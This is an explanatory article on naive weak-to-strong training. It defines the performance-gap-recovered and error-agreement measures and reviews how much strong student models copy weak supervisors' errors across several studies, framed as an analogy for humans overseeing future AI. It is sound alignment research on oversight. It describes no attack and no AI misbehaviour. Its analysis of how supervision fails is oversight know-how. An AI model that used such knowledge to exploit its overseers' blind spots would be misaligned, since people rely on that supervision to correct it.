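# Do strong models copy their weak supervisors' errors? Naive weak-to-strong training on moral judgement, arithmetic and other tasks

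## What is naive weak-to-strong training, and what counts as copying an error?

In weak-to-strong training, a capable language model (the strong student) learns a task from labels that a less capable model (the weak supervisor) has produced. Some of these weak labels are wrong. In the naive version, researchers fine-tune the student on the weak labels, which means they continue training an already pretrained model on the new task. They don't try to reduce the effect of the errors by filtering out doubtful labels, reweighting labels or adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A student trained this way might become more accurate than its supervisor, but it might also learn the supervisor's mistakes.

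Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI presented the procedure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for a problem they could not study directly. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate answers and training the models to favour the kinds of answers rated highly. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. It stops working when, for example, a model writes a million lines of complicated code, because no reviewer could reliably check that the code is safe and does what was asked. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, also titled *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes humans as the "weak supervisors" of such future models. In the experiment, a small language model takes the humans' place.

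The procedure could work because a strong model may already have learned from its pretraining text how to tell right answers from wrong ones. The weak labels would then only have to indicate which task to perform. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a follow-up post to the paper, gives truthfulness as an example. People train a model on questions they can answer and hope that it will also tell the truth on questions they can't.

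These experiments differ from humans supervising future models in two ways, and both could make copying look like a smaller problem than it will be. Future models will have trained on a great deal of human writing and will probably predict human judgements well, including the errors, whereas little in the student's training would have taught it to predict a small language model's errors. The student has also probably seen many of the test tasks, or similar ones, during pretraining. Burns and colleagues list both differences as limitations.

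### The three models

The procedure needs a supervisor, a student and a second copy of the strong model for comparison.

1. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. For their language tasks Burns and colleagues used half of each dataset here, and kept related items (those that share a question, for instance) together in the same half.
2. The supervisor labels the other half. The data has to be fresh, because a model labelling its own training items could repeat correct answers it has already seen, and its labels would then contain fewer errors than it normally makes.
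3. Researchers fine-tune the strong student on those weak labels.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have done with perfect supervision.

Burns and colleagues turned all their language tasks into two-way classification and trained the student on soft labels, which are the probabilities that the supervisor assigned to each class. A weak label could therefore be slightly wrong (55% for the wrong class) or very wrong (95%). On chess puzzles, the label was just the supervisor's most likely move. On the language tasks, they stopped training early, at the point where the student best matched the weak labels on held-out items. This still counts as naive training because the stopping rule doesn't use correct answers.

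Researchers score the student on a separate test set with correct labels. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the procedure with a Llama 3 student of 8 billion parameters and a Qwen1.5 supervisor of half a billion. It kept four separate sets: correct labels to train the supervisor, weak labels to train the student, more weak labels to decide when to stop training, and correct labels for the test. To measure copying, researchers also need the supervisor's predictions on the test items.

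The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have surpassed, but researchers still use the procedure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the weak model again stands in for humans, and AI agents search for better ways to train the strong one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses plain training on weak labels as one of the baselines for the agents to beat.

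### Measuring the student

The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a performance on the test set, usually accuracy. A PGR of 0 means the student performs the same as its supervisor, 1 means it reaches the ceiling, and a negative value means it performs worse than the supervisor. When the supervisor and ceiling are close, small changes in student accuracy produce large changes in PGR. If they score 88% and 90%, one percentage point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its results because all three models scored almost perfectly on them. It also computed PGR from the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive items above negative ones, so its values aren't directly comparable with those computed from accuracy. The ceiling requires correct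 labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate.

PGR contains no direct information about copying. For that, researchers compare the predictions of student and supervisor item by item:

agreement = test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer / all test items

agreement on errors = items on which the student gives the supervisor's wrong answer / items the supervisor gets wrong

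In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, each with two possible answers, the supervisor is 70% accurate. The student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 95% of the items the supervisor gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Supervisor wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

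The student's accuracy is 78.5%, and it agrees with the supervisor on 665 plus 180 items, or 84.5%. If the ceiling is 90%, PGR is (78.5 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 42.5%. A student is more accurate than its supervisor whenever it corrects more of the supervisor's errors than it adds of its own. This student corrects 120 and adds 35, so it beats its supervisor even though it repeats 180 of the supervisor's 300 errors.

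The general formulas for a two-answer task are short. Write *a* for the supervisor's accuracy, *r* for the student's agreement with the supervisor's correct answers, and *e* for agreement on errors:

student accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

agreement = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)*e*

If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must be repeating some errors, because agreement on correct answers alone cannot exceed *a*. Burns and colleagues used agreement above this level as a sign of copying. Subtracting student accuracy from agreement leaves (1 − *a*)(2*e* − 1), so agreement is higher than student accuracy exactly when the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors. In the example the difference is 6 points. Under perfect imitation it would be 30 points, the supervisor's entire error rate. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) contains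 a parallel result for students that learn a numerical output from a flawed teacher. Once imitation is perfect, the gap between matching the teacher and succeeding at the true task equals the teacher's own error.

Students with the same PGR can copy quite different shares of their supervisor's errors. Suppose another student also gets 785 items right, but keeps all 700 of the supervisor's correct answers and repairs only 85 errors, so it has copied 72% of the errors. A third, with the same score, keeps 595 of the correct answers and repairs 190 errors, so it has copied 37%. All three have a PGR of 42.5%. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, but so does one whose new mistakes cancel out its repairs.

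A student can also beat its supervisor without coming close to the ceiling. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for students that are linear in the labels, neither beating the supervisor nor being close to the ceiling implies the other. The ceiling can even lie below the supervisor if the student's representation suits the task badly, in which case PGR has no sensible interpretation.

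### Memorising, copying and forgetting

Researchers use "imitation" and "overfitting" for several ways that weak labels can harm a student model, and a falling test score alone does not show which one occurred.

One way a student can copy errors is by memorising individual training items with their wrong labels, then repeating those labels when it sees the same items again. This is textbook overfitting. It does not necessarily reduce accuracy much on new items, and memorised labels do not directly affect PGR because researchers compute it on a separate test set. EleutherAI distinguishes this kind of overfitting from perfect imitation of the supervisor, which gives a PGR of 0.

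Copying, in the sense that matters most here, means predicting the supervisor's errors on inputs that neither model has trained on. To do this, the student must have learned something general about how the supervisor answers, including where it goes wrong. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited training data, a student that fitted the weak labels exactly would imitate the supervisor perfectly. In some of their runs, the student's accuracy, measured against correct test labels, began to fall before it had gone through the training data once, so repeated exposure to particular items can't be the cause. This decline is called "overfitting to the supervisor".

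The remaining kind of damage is forgetting, in which fine-tuning makes the strong model worse at something it could do before. The pretraining data of the GPT-4 family contained chess games, so the strong models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues found that some strong students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles after training than before. Forgetting needs its own test because the PGR formula doesn't include the student's score before training. If the student in the worked example had been 82% accurate to begin with, training would have lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points, and its PGR would still be 42.5%.

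Forgetting and copying can overlap, because a student may lose a correct answer by learning the supervisor's wrong one. Comparing the student's predictions before and after training helps to separate them. If a correct answer has changed to the supervisor's error, copying is a plausible cause. Copying cannot explain the 35 items in the example that the supervisor got right and the student got wrong.

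A student can also behave quite differently on training items and new items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, over 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students reverted to their original tendencies more often on unseen items than on the training set. Agreement with the weak labels during training would therefore be a poor estimate of how much copying carries over to new items.

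### Why agreement on errors needs a baseline

If a student repeats 60% of its supervisor's errors, we can't attribute all of them to the weak labels, because two models can make the same mistake independently. Some items are hard for every model, some are ambiguous, and some may be mislabelled in the test set. On a task with two possible answers, even a model that flipped a coin would repeat about half of the supervisor's errors.

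The natural comparison is the ceiling model, the same strong model trained on correct labels. In the worked example, it gets 100 of the 1,000 items wrong. If its errors were independent of the supervisor's, about 30 of them would fall among the supervisor's 300, for a baseline of 10%. If all 100 did, the baseline would be 33%. The student's 60% is therefore 27 to 50 points above the baseline for any overlap between those two cases. Even with the higher baseline, the ceiling model gets the right answer on at least 80 of the 180 items that the student and supervisor both get wrong, and the student's errors on those items are the ones best described as copied.

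Goel and colleagues split their test items in this way, by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Where only the supervisor was wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time on average, so on these two-answer tasks it repeated the supervisor's error 28.1% of the time. They trained with a confidence loss, an added term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak label. Naive training, which lacks this term, may well produce more copying. Where only the ceiling model was wrong, the student was still right 42.2% of the time, which suggests that following the supervisor can also pass on knowledge the strong model lacks. The ceiling model was 86.3% accurate on average, but a student that got every item right that either the ceiling model or the supervisor could get right would reach 89.2%, so the "ceiling" in PGR is a reference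 point that a student could in principle exceed.

A second kind of correction uses accuracies alone. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of items by chance, so high raw agreement between good models means little. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study of image classifiers and humans, to allow for this:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

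"Observed" is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. For the student and supervisor above, the expected share is 0.7 × 0.785 + 0.3 × 0.215, or 61.4%, and the observed share is 84.5%. Their error consistency is therefore about 0.60, where zero would mean no more overlap than chance.

This measure is hard to compare across pairs of models in weak-to-strong experiments, where the models differ widely in accuracy by design. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) proves that a mismatch in accuracy limits how high the value can go. A ceiling model at 90% accuracy and a supervisor at 70% can't exceed 0.41, even if the supervisor also makes every one of the ceiling model's errors. The student, at 78.5%, could reach 0.78 with the same supervisor. Part of any difference between those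 two pairs would come from accuracy alone, so it is safer to report agreement on errors for the student and the ceiling model side by side, on the same items.

The number of possible answers also matters. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match, because both models are wrong. This is harmless when there are only two options, since only one of them can be wrong. But if the answer to an arithmetic problem is 42, and the supervisor answers 36 and the student 48, the student has made its own mistake. Goel and colleagues developed a measure called CAPA partly for this reason. It compares the probabilities that two models give to each option, so different wrong answers count as disagreement, and then subtracts the overlap expected by chance. Agreement on errors, as defined above, also requires the same wrong answer. Two models rarely arrive at the same wrong number by chance,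 so 60% agreement on errors would be much stronger evidence of copying on arithmetic problems than on yes-or-no moral questions. It would still have to be checked against the ceiling model, because two models that skip the same step can reach the same wrong total without either having learned from the other.

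## How much did students copy in the first experiments?

Burns and colleagues found two signs of copying in their 2023 experiments. Students' accuracy on correct test labels often rose and then fell during training, and students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. But larger students repeated a smaller share of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues didn't compare these figures with how often the ceiling model agreed with the supervisors' errors, so their results are better evidence that students copied than of how much they copied.

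### Three kinds of task

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. They shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

The 22 language tasks include sentiment, reading comprehension, science questions and commonsense reasoning. Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-way classification by pairing each question with one candidate answer at a time and asking whether that answer was correct. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Four of the tasks come from parts of the ETHICS dataset other than commonsense morality, and none of the 22 consists of arithmetic word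 problems. The paper's graphs label the datasets only with random numbers, so readers can't tell which curve belongs to which task.

In the chess task, the model is given the moves that led to a position and must write the best next move, so there are many possible wrong answers. In reward modelling, the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train assistants, and Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's private data for ChatGPT. The "correct" label is the reply a human labeller chose, so some apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

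The training differed between the three kinds of task:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training data | Half of each dataset | 50,000 puzzles | Half of the comparisons |
| Student's training data | The other half | Another 50,000 puzzles | The other half |
| Weak label | Probability of each class | Most likely move | Probability that the second reply is better |
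| Epochs (passes through the data) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Items per training step | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | At the best match to held-out weak labels | None | None |

Chess students trained on each weak label five times and reward-modelling students only once, so the chess students had much more opportunity to memorise the labels. Burns and colleagues chose their training settings using smaller models and eight of the language datasets. They did not use GPT-4 or the other datasets for this, so the main results are less likely to come from tuning.

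### Naive results by task

On the language tasks, students beat their supervisors at almost every combination of sizes. Median PGR over the 22 tasks was above 20% even when a very small model supervised a very large one, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student it was about 25%, so about three quarters of the gap remained.

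Chess results were more mixed. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and the student's accuracy hardly changed, whatever the student's size. When supervisor and student were closer in size, PGR could exceed 40%. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. Part of this fall follows from the formula, because larger students have higher ceilings. If a supervisor solves 30% of puzzles and its student solves 40%, PGR is 50% when the ceiling is 50%, but 20% when the ceiling is 80%.

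Reward modelling had the worst results. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even for models of fairly similar size.

A PGR of 10% doesn't mean that a student copied nearly all of its supervisor's errors. If the supervisor picks the preferred reply 65% of the time and the ceiling is 75%, a student with that PGR could have copied 97% of the errors or only 66%, depending on how many new mistakes it made.

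A small experiment with images tested whether students beat their supervisors only because the tasks had appeared in their pretraining data. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 pictures from the ImageNet dataset. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. Burns and colleagues left these models unchanged and trained a linear classifier on their internal representations.

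| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the right labels in pretraining. However, a linear classifier on fixed representations can learn far fewer of a supervisor's peculiarities than a fully fine-tuned large model can. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the role of prior exposure to the task than about copying.

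### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The student's accuracy against the correct labels typically rose throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

To estimate how much this reduced performance, Burns and colleagues found the point in training when each student was most accurate on the correct test labels. Nobody could stop there in practice, because finding that point requires the correct answers. Stopping there gave a PGR about 5 percentage points higher than at the end of training on reward modelling, and 15 points higher on the language tasks. The stopping rule they used for the language tasks, which relied on held-out weak labels, left PGR 10 points below its best value, so it avoided only about a third of the loss.

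These losses are modest when measured in accuracy. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are also slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck.

Forgetting could produce the same rise and fall, so the curves alone don't show that the students were copying.

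### Agreement with the supervisor

Naive students agreed with their supervisors at a high rate, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This was true for all three kinds of task and all model sizes.

On a two-answer task, this result shows that the student's errors are not independent of the supervisor's. If they were independent, and the supervisor did better than guessing, agreement would be lower than the supervisor's accuracy. For example, a student that is 85% accurate would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor on only 64% of items.

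The student's agreement with its supervisor doesn't rule out shared difficulty. In the previous section's worked example, the ceiling model could agree with the supervisor on up to 80% of items without seeing any weak labels.

Better evidence comes from runs in which Burns and colleagues changed the training but kept the same models and test items. When they added a confidence loss on the language tasks, students agreed with the supervisor less often, mostly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. Shared difficulty can't explain this drop, since the items were the same, so fitting the weak labels must have caused at least some of the naive students' repeated errors.

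### Larger students repeated fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less on the language tasks, especially on items the supervisor got wrong. One might expect the opposite, since larger students have more capacity to fit whatever labels they receive. The trend remained when they measured how closely the student's probabilities matched the supervisor's instead of counting identical answers. They didn't use early stopping in this comparison, so it can't explain the trend. Overall agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modelling.

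Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may not easily fit the errors of a smaller pretrained model, at least from the limited data used in fine-tuning. They point to earlier work on knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Researchers had found it surprisingly hard to get the student to match the teacher, even when the student had enough capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues then tested their suggestion with artificial errors that were easier or harder to imitate.

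Part of the trend probably arises because larger models make fewer mistakes of every kind, so they would repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors even without training on weak labels. The ceiling model's agreement with those errors should therefore also fall with size, so copying is better measured by the difference between student and ceiling. Suppose a small student repeats 70% of its supervisor's errors and a ceiling model of the same size repeats 50%, while a large student repeats 50% and its ceiling model 25%. The large student repeats fewer errors overall, but its excess over the ceiling model is 25 percentage points, compared with 20 for the small student. The published trend is compatible with larger students copying less, the same amount, or somewhat more by this measure.

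On chess, lower agreement did not reliably mean higher accuracy. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy hardly changed with student size. If a student agrees with its supervisor less often but is no more accurate, some of its disagreements must be new mistakes.

The accuracy curves are compatible with the agreement results, even though the pairs with the largest gaps had the clearest falls in accuracy. The curves compare a student with itself at its best moment, while the agreement results compare students of different sizes after training. A large student could therefore overfit more than a small one and still copy fewer errors. For example, the large student might repeat 40% of the supervisor's errors at its best moment and 50% by the end, while the small student repeats 70% throughout.

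### EleutherAI's replication

The GPT-4 family base models are not public, so outside researchers have had to repeat the work with other models. EleutherAI repeated the language tasks with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It used the same 22 datasets, including one science dataset in two versions, with and without supporting passages, and added two more, for a total of 25. It trained every model for three epochs using LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

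PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that remained after EleutherAI left out the four with nearly perfect scores, three of which come from ETHICS.

This headline result is not a result about naive training. EleutherAI's default was cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, with an added confidence loss, and only its plain cross-entropy runs count as naive. It compared four options:

- Plain cross-entropy on the weak labels.
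- The confidence loss, which moved the training target halfway from the weak label to the student's own current yes-or-no answer.
- An entropy loss, which did the same with the student's current probability instead of a definite answer, and so penalised uncertainty.
- A confidence window, which used plain cross-entropy but skipped items on which the student was already confident.

None of the alternatives was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. The confidence loss came closest, with better results on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI tested whether a typical dataset would benefit and got p-values of 0.135 for the mean and 0.079 for a rank-based test, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. Counting only wins, and treating the datasets as independent, at least 16 wins out of 21 would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. The rank-based test also takes account of the size of each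 difference and gave a weaker result, so the differences on the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse must have been larger than its typical gain.

So naive training did about as well as the default at this scale, which makes the replication fairly good evidence for naive training too, although the finding that PGR was positive on every dataset comes from the default runs. EleutherAI warns that the similarity may not hold for larger models. Its student had 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor, which is a 256-fold difference in computing power if, as EleutherAI roughly assumes, computing power grows with the square of the parameter count. The widest gaps in the 2023 experiments were far larger. In the corresponding part of the graph by Burns and colleagues, the confidence loss also makes little difference.

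EleutherAI also tried to get cleaner labels from the strong model. In one experiment, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama learned from the new labels. If the student had corrected some of the supervisor's errors, the new labels should have been better. EleutherAI did this twice in succession and saw no consistent improvement.

In other experiments, EleutherAI trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the weak labels from Llama's internal activations. A probe can't learn as much as the full model, so it might miss the supervisor's more complicated errors and pick up only the main pattern. EleutherAI tried using the probes' predictions directly, using them to remove the roughly 10% of training items where probe and weak label disagreed most, and using them to replace all the weak labels. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary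 weak-to-strong training, although the probes beat the student on a few datasets.

EleutherAI interprets its results to mean that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's ability on these tasks. If so, copied errors did little to lower these students' performance. But the relabelling result could also have occurred because the student had learned some of the supervisor's errors and passed them on to the fresh copy through its new labels. Measuring how often students agreed with their supervisors' errors would help distinguish these explanations, but EleutherAI reported performance and PGR instead. Its replication supports the finding that students beat their supervisors but doesn't test the findings about copying.

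### Results with newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 often includes naive training as the baseline for a new method, so it provides many accuracy figures but less information on which errors the students made. Goel and colleagues counted repeated errors on newer open models, but they used a confidence loss instead of naive training.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which covers the small Pythia and GPT-2 models, reports the result closest to full imitation. When Pythia-70M supervised students with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, the students approached the supervisor's accuracy and its calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Similar accuracy alone would be weak evidence of imitation, but similar calibration as well makes imitation a more likely explanation.

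*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a text classification experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B. Naive PGR was 31% in the ordinary setting and 11% under a distribution shift, a change in the kind of data. The student beat its supervisor by nearly the same amount in each setting, 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points. PGR fell mainly because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was wider under the shift.

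In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used the newer Qwen3 and OLMo2 families on five question-answering datasets and on chess puzzles. They don't report PGR as defined here, but their accuracy figures are enough to calculate it.

Accuracy also sets an upper limit on copying. Every copied error is an error by the student, so the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copied can't exceed the student's error rate divided by the supervisor's. The last column below gives this limit for the largest student in each family.

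| Source and task | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR | Most errors it could have copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, ordinary setting | Llama 1B → 8B | 69.7% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 31% | 98% |
| The same, shifted data | Llama 1B → 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 11% | 99% |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, questions | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% | 44% |
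| The same | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 97% | 30% |
| The same, chess | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 38% | 86% |
| The same, chess | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% | 66% |

The high PGRs on question answering are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the supervisor on correct labels, whereas Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the accuracy of question-answering supervisors that had not been fine-tuned. Their students were also far ahead of the supervisors before training. OLMo2 13B already scored 73.8%, and naive training raised this by less than one point, although correct labels would have raised it by more than seven. Its PGR is 83% almost entirely because of what it could do before training. The supervisor's errors did not replace that knowledge, but they may have prevented the student from learning much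 more. Qwen3 14B improved more, from 79.4% to 86.0%, most of the way to its ceiling of 87.0%.

The Qwen3 chess result differs sharply from the 2023 pattern, in which tiny supervisors led to a PGR near zero. The Qwen3 supervisor solved only 6.9% of test puzzles, so the great majority of its training labels were presumably wrong too, yet its largest student nearly reached the ceiling. The students' starting points may explain some of the difference. All the models scored 0% on this test before chess training, so even poor labels could teach them the required answer format. In the 2023 experiments, the strong models could already solve some puzzles, so poor labels could make them worse. Greater capability can't explain the whole gain, because a second copy of Qwen3 0.6B, trained on labels from the first, reached 10.6%. The OLMo2 students, with PGRs of 35% and 38%, are closer to the better 2023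 chess results.

None of these experiments follows up the reward-modelling work as closely, but Anthropic has reported results on chat tasks. Two of its researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The methods were improvements on naive training, and chat tasks may differ from predicting preferences between replies, but the low PGR still makes it harder to attribute the poor reward-modelling results of 2023 to the age of the models. Newer students also still overfit. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes the problem as significant, explains it by strong models' ability to fit wrong labels closely, and tests a remedy on two mathematics benchmarks with three families of models.

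## Which kinds of error does the student copy?

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student's performance depends on both its weak supervisor's accuracy and whether the student can predict the supervisor's errors from the input. The student learns the errors it can predict along with the task, while the others tend to cancel out over many training items. Tests with artificial errors support this. It is less clear how predictable real supervisors' errors are, especially when the supervisors are people.

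### Why predictability matters

Naive training rewards a student for predicting the supervisor's labels. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the student already knows how to do it. If the supervisor is wrong on a random 30% of questions, the correct answer is still the best prediction for every label, because each label has a 70% chance of being correct and nothing in the question indicates which labels are wrong. But if the supervisor is wrong on the longest 30% of questions and right on the rest, the student can match every label by answering the long questions wrongly.

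Many error patterns lie between these extremes. On a two-answer task, a pattern changes the best prediction only if there is a group of items with more wrong labels than right ones. The table shows four hypothetical supervisors, all 70% accurate. In each case, the student knows the right answers, can recognise each group of items, and has enough data to learn which label is more common in each group.

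| Where the supervisor makes errors | Student's accuracy | Share of errors copied |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of all items, at random | 100% | 0% |
| 45% of the harder half, 15% of the easier half | 100% | 0% |
| 60% of the hardest two-fifths, 10% of the rest | 60% | 80% |
| All of the longest 30%, none of the rest | 70% | 100% |

The supervisor's errors in the second row are systematic, because they are three times as common on hard items, but the student would not copy them. In the third row, the student is less accurate than its supervisor because it gets every hard item wrong, including the ones the supervisor got right. With soft labels, the student learns the average probability that the supervisor gives each answer, so high-confidence errors influence it more than low-confidence ones.

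Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of "learnable mistakes" that follows the same logic. Write *Y* for the true answer, *E* for the evaluator's answer and *x* for everything the model can observe. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question,

most probable value of *E* given *x* ≠ most probable value of *Y* given *x*

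Whether an error counts as predictable or random depends on what the student can observe and work out, so the same error can be predictable for one student and random for another. A small language model normally gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors always have some cause, but they are random for a student that can't find the pattern. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating its supervisor would do worse after naive training.

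### Experiments with artificial errors

Burns and colleagues ran a simplified experiment on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, to control how predictable the errors were. The supervisor and student were linear classifiers trained on a mid-sized GPT-4 family model's internal representation of each question, which is a long list of numbers. The supervisor could use only the first part of the list. The student could use more of it, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

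With these fully predictable errors, students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. The students agreed with their supervisors on test items far more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and the training method slightly penalised large weights.

For comparison, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on this set became much more accurate than its labels. Both sets were equally accurate, so the difference between these students and those trained on the supervisors' labels came from the kind of error in each set.

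They also mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping varying shares of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers from the list. A student with access to the whole list got close to the original supervisor's accuracy, so it had removed the added noise but had not improved much on that supervisor.

A student can therefore achieve a respectable PGR by removing noise alone. Suppose the original supervisor is 80% accurate and randomly flipping 20% of its labels lowers their accuracy to 68%. If the student recovers to 80% and the ceiling is 90%, its PGR relative to the noisy labels is 55%, even though it may have copied every one of the original supervisor's errors.

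Adding noise does not easily prevent copying either. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to ordinary weak labels, students matched the original labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. The noise made the pattern of errors harder to learn but did not remove it.

The SciQ experiment is a clean test of the hypothesis but a poor guide to how much copying to expect elsewhere, because its design guaranteed that the student could represent the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tested more varied errors on language tasks, comparing the usual weak labels with five artificial sets, all with the same error rate.

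| Label set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompts | Those for the items with the most characters |
| Shortest prompts | Those for the items with the fewest characters |
| Ceiling model unsure | Those for the items on which the ceiling model is least confident |
| Ceiling model confidently correct | Those for the items the ceiling model gets right with most confidence |

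PGR and the course of training both varied widely between the sets. Students trained on labels from a real weak supervisor often improved early and then overfit. They overfit much faster when the errors fell on the longest prompts. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

Real weak-model errors thus appear to be partly predictable, easier to learn than random flips but harder than a rule about length. The length rule is an extreme case because it mislabels every item above a certain length. A real supervisor would rarely fail on every item in such an easily recognised group. Random errors, by contrast, are so favourable to the student that good results with them reveal little about real supervision. Burns and colleagues also make this point and say that the errors to study are the ones humans make.

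Another experiment made imitation as easy as possible by writing the weak label into the prompt. Each item ended with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same words with "incorrect", depending on the supervisor's prediction. Average PGR for naive training fell to 0.002 (reported uncertainty 0.003), from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046, from about 0.8 on the original tasks, although students still did noticeably better than their supervisors on several tasks.

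The weak labels were no less accurate than before, so the loss of PGR must be due to how easily the student could predict them. However, the student could do this by repeating a word from the prompt, without learning anything about the supervisor's weaknesses. The experiment shows what happens when a student can predict its supervisor perfectly, but not how close a student could come to this by learning patterns of error from examples.

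### Errors on difficult items

Most real supervisors make more errors on hard items than on easy ones. Burns and colleagues studied a simplified version of this problem, which they call easy-to-hard generalisation, by training models on easy items with correct labels and testing them on harder ones. The students had no wrong labels to copy, so these experiments measure how well a student does on hard items without any supervision on them.

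The difficulty ratings for chess came from the website Lichess, which treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between player and puzzle, so puzzles have Elo ratings just as players do. Models learned from puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, and puzzles rated 2,000 or more counted as hard.

Even models trained on very easy puzzles did well on the full test set and beat the same models without chess fine-tuning. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. But on the hard puzzles, fine-tuned models did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. So some of the harm that weak labels seem to cause on hard items could occur even if every label were correct. The ratings are only a rough guide here, because they reflect how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models predicted only the first move.

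Language datasets rarely come with difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues rated each item by the smallest model that could reliably answer it after training on correct labels. They then trained models on items up to different difficulty cutoffs, keeping the number of items the same. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder items, but for smaller models it began to fall once the items were beyond those models' ability. Large models trained only on easy items often did well.

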